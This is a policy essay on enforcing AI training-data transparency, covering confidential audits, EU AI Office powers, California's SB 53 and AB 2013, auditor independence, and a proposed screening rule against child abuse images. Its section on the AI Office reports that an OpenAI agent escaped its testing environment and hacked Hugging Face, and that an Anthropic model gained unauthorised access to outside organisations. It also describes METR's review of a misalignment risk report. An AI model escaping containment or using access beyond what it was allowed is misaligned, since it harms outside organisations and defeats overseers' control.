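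People also need to be able to act on a positive answer from a lookup service. EU data protection law already lets people ask a company whether it is processing their personal data, and a lookup service would make that right much easier to use. For copyright, AB 412, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring developers to answer owners' questions about their works.

### Telling regulators more than the public

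Developers could protect their trade secrets by giving a regulator or an accredited auditor the full account in confidence, including the datasets, their proportions, the filters and the test results. The public would get a short version, with the auditor's statement of which claims it had checked. This mainly fixes the second step, truthfulness. It also means that someone competent reads the full account, and a regulator can act on what it reads.

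The EU already has part of this system. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. The AI Office can demand this documentation in confidence. Most open-source providers are exempt unless their models are among the most powerful. The Act doesn't require anyone to compare the documentation with the public summary, though adding this check would take fairly little effort.

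Matulionyte is doubtful about having a certification body confirm that a developer has cleared the copyright in its data. She thinks this could work for small datasets with clear licences, but not for billions of items whose authors are often unknown. The certifier would also have to decide which countries' laws applied, and developers would probably pass the cost on to users. Even with certification, an author might want to know whether a model was trained on her work.

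These are good objections to copyright certification, but they matter less for safety, because an auditor can measure how much data a filter removed, or search for known abuse images, without working out who owns the data.

### What METR learned from withheld examples

Confidential access can let reviewers see evidence that a company withholds from the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has used such access to review the risks of models, though not training data summaries. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

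Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An auditor could learn just as much from examples of what a data filter had missed.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. It has since begun giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows such information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

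Greater access came with more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

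Readers have to trust METR on much of this, which is better than having to rely on Anthropic alone, provided METR is competent and independent.

### What the AI Office did when voluntary documents fell short

A regulator with legal powers can demand information that companies don't volunteer. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

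As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January, but the Commission had confirmed only the requests. Legal experts question how far the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

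The AI Office can use the same powers to check a training data summary. If a provider writes that it "may use" certain filters, the office can ask which ones it used and what they removed. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, so a provider takes a greater risk by being vague in a reply to the office than on a web page. But the office has to choose its cases, and it started these two only after the models had broken into other organisations' systems.

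### A central register, and people paid to read it

A good summary still does nothing if nobody finds it, which is a failure at the third step. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office consider hosting every summary on one portal, with an online form that guides providers through the questions. Their other recommendations to the office are:

- structured fields for the version, the publication date and links to earlier versions;
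- a field showing whether the model is new or a modified one, with a link to the original model's summary;
- a fuller guide to what each answer should contain;
- workshops to test whether the intended readers can understand and use the fields;
- details or links that help with other laws, such as the legal basis for using personal data.

They also ask providers to follow the template closely, keep old versions available and say when a question doesn't apply. These changes are modest, and most would cost little. Testing the form on readers is among the best supported measures, since borrowers understood their loans much better after FTC researchers redesigned the disclosures.

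A register could also show which summaries are missing. Each provider would enter its models and state whether the summary was published, not yet due or not required. Researchers could then tell whether a company such as IBM had broken the rule or had published its summary somewhere hard to find. But the recommendations would do little to make providers name the domains they scraped, so the register would make vague answers easier to find without making them more specific.

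Someone also has to read the summaries. Mozilla paid for the Dublin group's assessment, but public oversight is fragile if it depends on a private funder with strong views on disclosure. A public body could use a levy on large developers to pay several groups to assess the summaries, without controlling what the groups publish. Twenty researchers at €100,000 each would cost €2 million a year, or about €67,000 for each of 30 developers.

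Researchers would need samples of the data to answer harder questions. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by requiring very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks. Companies might object that campaigners would use the access to look for grounds to sue. Approval would therefore have to depend on secure handling of the data and a defined research question that limits which data are needed. A child safety group, for example, would not need access to novels.

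### Penalties for false or empty answers

California's penalty of up to $2,500 for violating AB 2013 gives developers little reason to be precise. Another state law, SB 53, is a better model. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. California could add a similar rule to AB 2013 and treat evasive answers as a failure to disclose. A developer that knows its data include copyrighted books would then have to say so, rather than say that the data "may" include them.

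There is good evidence from pollution control that visible fines deter violations. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills, which had seen that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The result may not fully apply to training data disclosure, because water pollution is easier to measure than the accuracy of a data summary. But a missing domain list is easy to spot, and fining a provider early for omitting one might persuade others to publish theirs.

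Fines are an inexpensive way to get developers to answer honestly, if regulators can recognise a bad answer. But a developer may still lose more in copyright claims by disclosing its data than it would pay in fines for withholding it. Legislators could instead remove the advantage of withholding. Under the TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in Congress in 2024, a copyright owner could demand training records, and a court would presume copying if the developer refused to provide them. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing what it had used.

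### Matulionyte's framework

Matulionyte's 2026 article in *IDEA*, a University of New Hampshire law journal, proposes a flexible, accountable and holistic framework as a broader answer to the conflict between disclosure and copyright.

Under a flexible approach, developers would have one general duty to provide effective transparency and could choose how to fulfil it. An industry code or standard would list suitable measures for different kinds of dataset, such as publishing the data, writing a detailed summary or having the data certified. A developer could also use its own method if that method gave copyright holders enough information to exercise their rights.

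Matulionyte proposes building accountability into the framework by giving each organisation in the supply chain its own duties. Dataset creators would record each item's source, owner and licence, as far as was reasonable. Model developers would document which datasets they used and how they processed them, and the company that sells the finished system would answer to the public. This would restore something like the rule on merged datasets that California dropped from AB 2013.

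She uses "holistic" to mean that legislators should reform copyright law at the same time. They should decide which uses of data in training need permission, because she sees no copyright reason to require disclosure of uses that don't. They should also consider a practical way for developers to get permission to use large numbers of works. She thinks it unfair to make developers disclose their data, which exposes them to lawsuits, if they have no practical way to get licences.

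The supply chain duties are probably the most useful part. They fix the first step, because a developer can't describe a dataset properly if its creator kept no records. Flexibility is riskier, because a general duty of "effective" transparency could be as hard to enforce as California's "high-level summary". A developer allowed to choose its measures would also have good reason to pick the least revealing one, so the code would need to set a minimum for each kind of dataset. Her framework is also meant for copyright holders, so it would need other tests of effectiveness for safety.

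### Rules for the data themselves

Legislators can also regulate the data directly, which skips most of the steps in the chain. A law requiring developers to screen out known abuse images acts on the fifth step, because they must change the data whether or not anybody reads a summary.

Article 10 of the AI Act is the EU's main example. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans, and not to general-purpose models as such. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, take steps to correct those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose, and must suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

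A company that trained hiring software only on the records of a mostly male workforce would therefore have to find the problem and address it. Under AB 2013, a developer whose model generates text for job interviews could train it on the same records, describe them accurately and leave them unchanged.

Article 10 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. This is a fair reason, since "sufficiently representative" means little until someone explains how to measure it. But the EU's summary requirement is now in force while its clearest data-quality rule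 doesn't apply yet. Until it does, applicants still have the protection of existing discrimination and data protection law.

There is no direct evidence yet on whether Article 10 will work. Filters for hazardous biology can be cheap, but a poorly chosen one may achieve nothing, so a law should require developers to test the filter's effect on small models. The main objection is that officials could decide which science a model may learn. This objection is weak for abuse images, which are illegal to possess, and much stronger for biology papers that doctors and vaccine researchers need. For such papers, a law could allow access for trusted users and set the required level of protection without listing forbidden papers.

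### Model tests, incident reports and whistleblowers

Data rules can't prevent every dangerous behaviour, so developers also have to test the finished model. Test results show how the model behaves, which a description of its training data leaves out. Incident reports then show what the tests missed. Because these reports start from harm that has happened or nearly happened, a regulator doesn't need to guess which dataset matters.

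SB 53 has combined these measures in California since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any.

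Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents that count as critical involve death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting requirement, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the breach under that law.

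SB 53 also forbids companies to punish certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell whoever used it what they are doing in response. These rules help with the second step, truthfulness. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%.

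SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably doesn't cover an engineer who knows that her company omitted pirated novels from its training data summary. California's general employment law may protect her if she reports a breach of AB 2013. Extending SB 53's reporting channel to data summaries would cost little, since the companies already have to run it. Some complaints would be mistaken or malicious, and a regulator would need staff to sort them.

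### Audits can also become a ritual

Power's criticism of auditing applies to several of these proposals. An auditor could collect a fee for confirming that a company has a data policy without ever examining the data. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that even METR can't properly check Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, accepted free use of AI companies' models for its research, and worked in a building that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time. METR itself had disclosed its social ties to AI company staff.

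Gyges is right about the legal weakness, because a company that can dismiss its inspector has more power over it than a bank has over a government supervisor. Even so, METR (2026) publicly found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but these don't show that any model became safer.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how to make auditors more honest. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution standard,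 and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

AI regulators could copy the Gujarat scheme almost exactly. Developers would pay into a pool, and a public body would choose the auditors. The auditors would have to test the filters and search the data themselves, and a second team would repeat a few of the searches. Finding enough independent people with the right skills would be harder than in Gujarat, since many of the best candidates work for AI companies or used to.

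### The burden on small developers

New duties also cost small companies proportionally more. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%, according to Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. AB 2013, which has no size threshold, could similarly favour large developers if California made it much stricter.

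Each duty should be proportionate to the danger and to what the company can afford. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small firms the most expensive work, and the EU template already lets them list fewer domains. A central register could supply the form, and audit pool fees could depend on revenue. Small developers have written the best EU summaries so far, so they are evidently capable of disclosure itself.

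Exempting small developers from every requirement would be a mistake, because LAION itself was a small non-profit. For a danger like illegal images, it makes more sense to give them a free screening service than to excuse them from screening.

### A revised rule for image generators

Child abuse images in training data are a good harm to start with. Almost everyone agrees that developers should remove them, and tools for finding known examples already exist. A revised disclosure rule could work like this:

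| Part of the rule | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Harm | An image generator learns from known images of child sexual abuse |
| Duty | The developer compares every training image with child protection bodies' lists of fingerprints, and removes and reports matches before training |
| Disclosure | An entry in a public register gives the number of images checked, the number removed, the date of the lists and the result of the audit |
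| User | Websites and cloud companies that distribute models |
| Decision | Whether to offer the model for download or use |
| Check | An assigned auditor tests the filter with harmless marker images and searches the final training data |
| Consequence | Distributors may not offer a model without a valid entry; a false entry brings a fine and withdrawal of the model |

A company that already decides which models to host could check the register as part of its normal work, without having to understand training data or compare long summaries. Its checks would protect ordinary users without requiring them to read anything.

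The auditor would add harmless pictures to the incoming data and put their fingerprints on the lists, without telling the developer which they were. Nobody would have to handle illegal images to run the test. Some markers would be resized or slightly altered copies, because real images circulate in that form too. If a filter misses a fraction *m* of such images, the chance that it catches all *n* markers is:

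(1 − *m*)^*n*

A filter that misses 1% of markers has just under a 5% chance of catching all 299 (0.99^299). A filter that catches them all therefore probably misses fewer than one in a hundred. If the filter misses any, the developer would have to fix it and screen the whole dataset again.

Computing the fingerprints for a dataset of 5.85 billion images might cost only around $800, assuming that each takes a hundredth of a second, or about 16,000 hours in total on one processor, and that processor time costs five cents an hour. The auditor's time would cost far more. Child protection bodies restrict access to their lists, so they would probably have to run the matching service themselves, with public money.

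A dishonest developer could still show the auditor one dataset and train on another. Training records wouldn't reliably expose a small omission, which is one reason to protect employees who report one. Fingerprints also miss new images, and a model can sometimes combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary photographs of children. The distributor should therefore also require that a legally authorized body test the finished model.

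People could still get unregistered models from websites outside the law's reach, and withdrawing a model wouldn't delete the copies already on people's computers. The screening therefore has to happen before release. Under this rule, before releasing Stable Diffusion in 2022, its developers would have had to run the kind of search that Thiel ran a year later.
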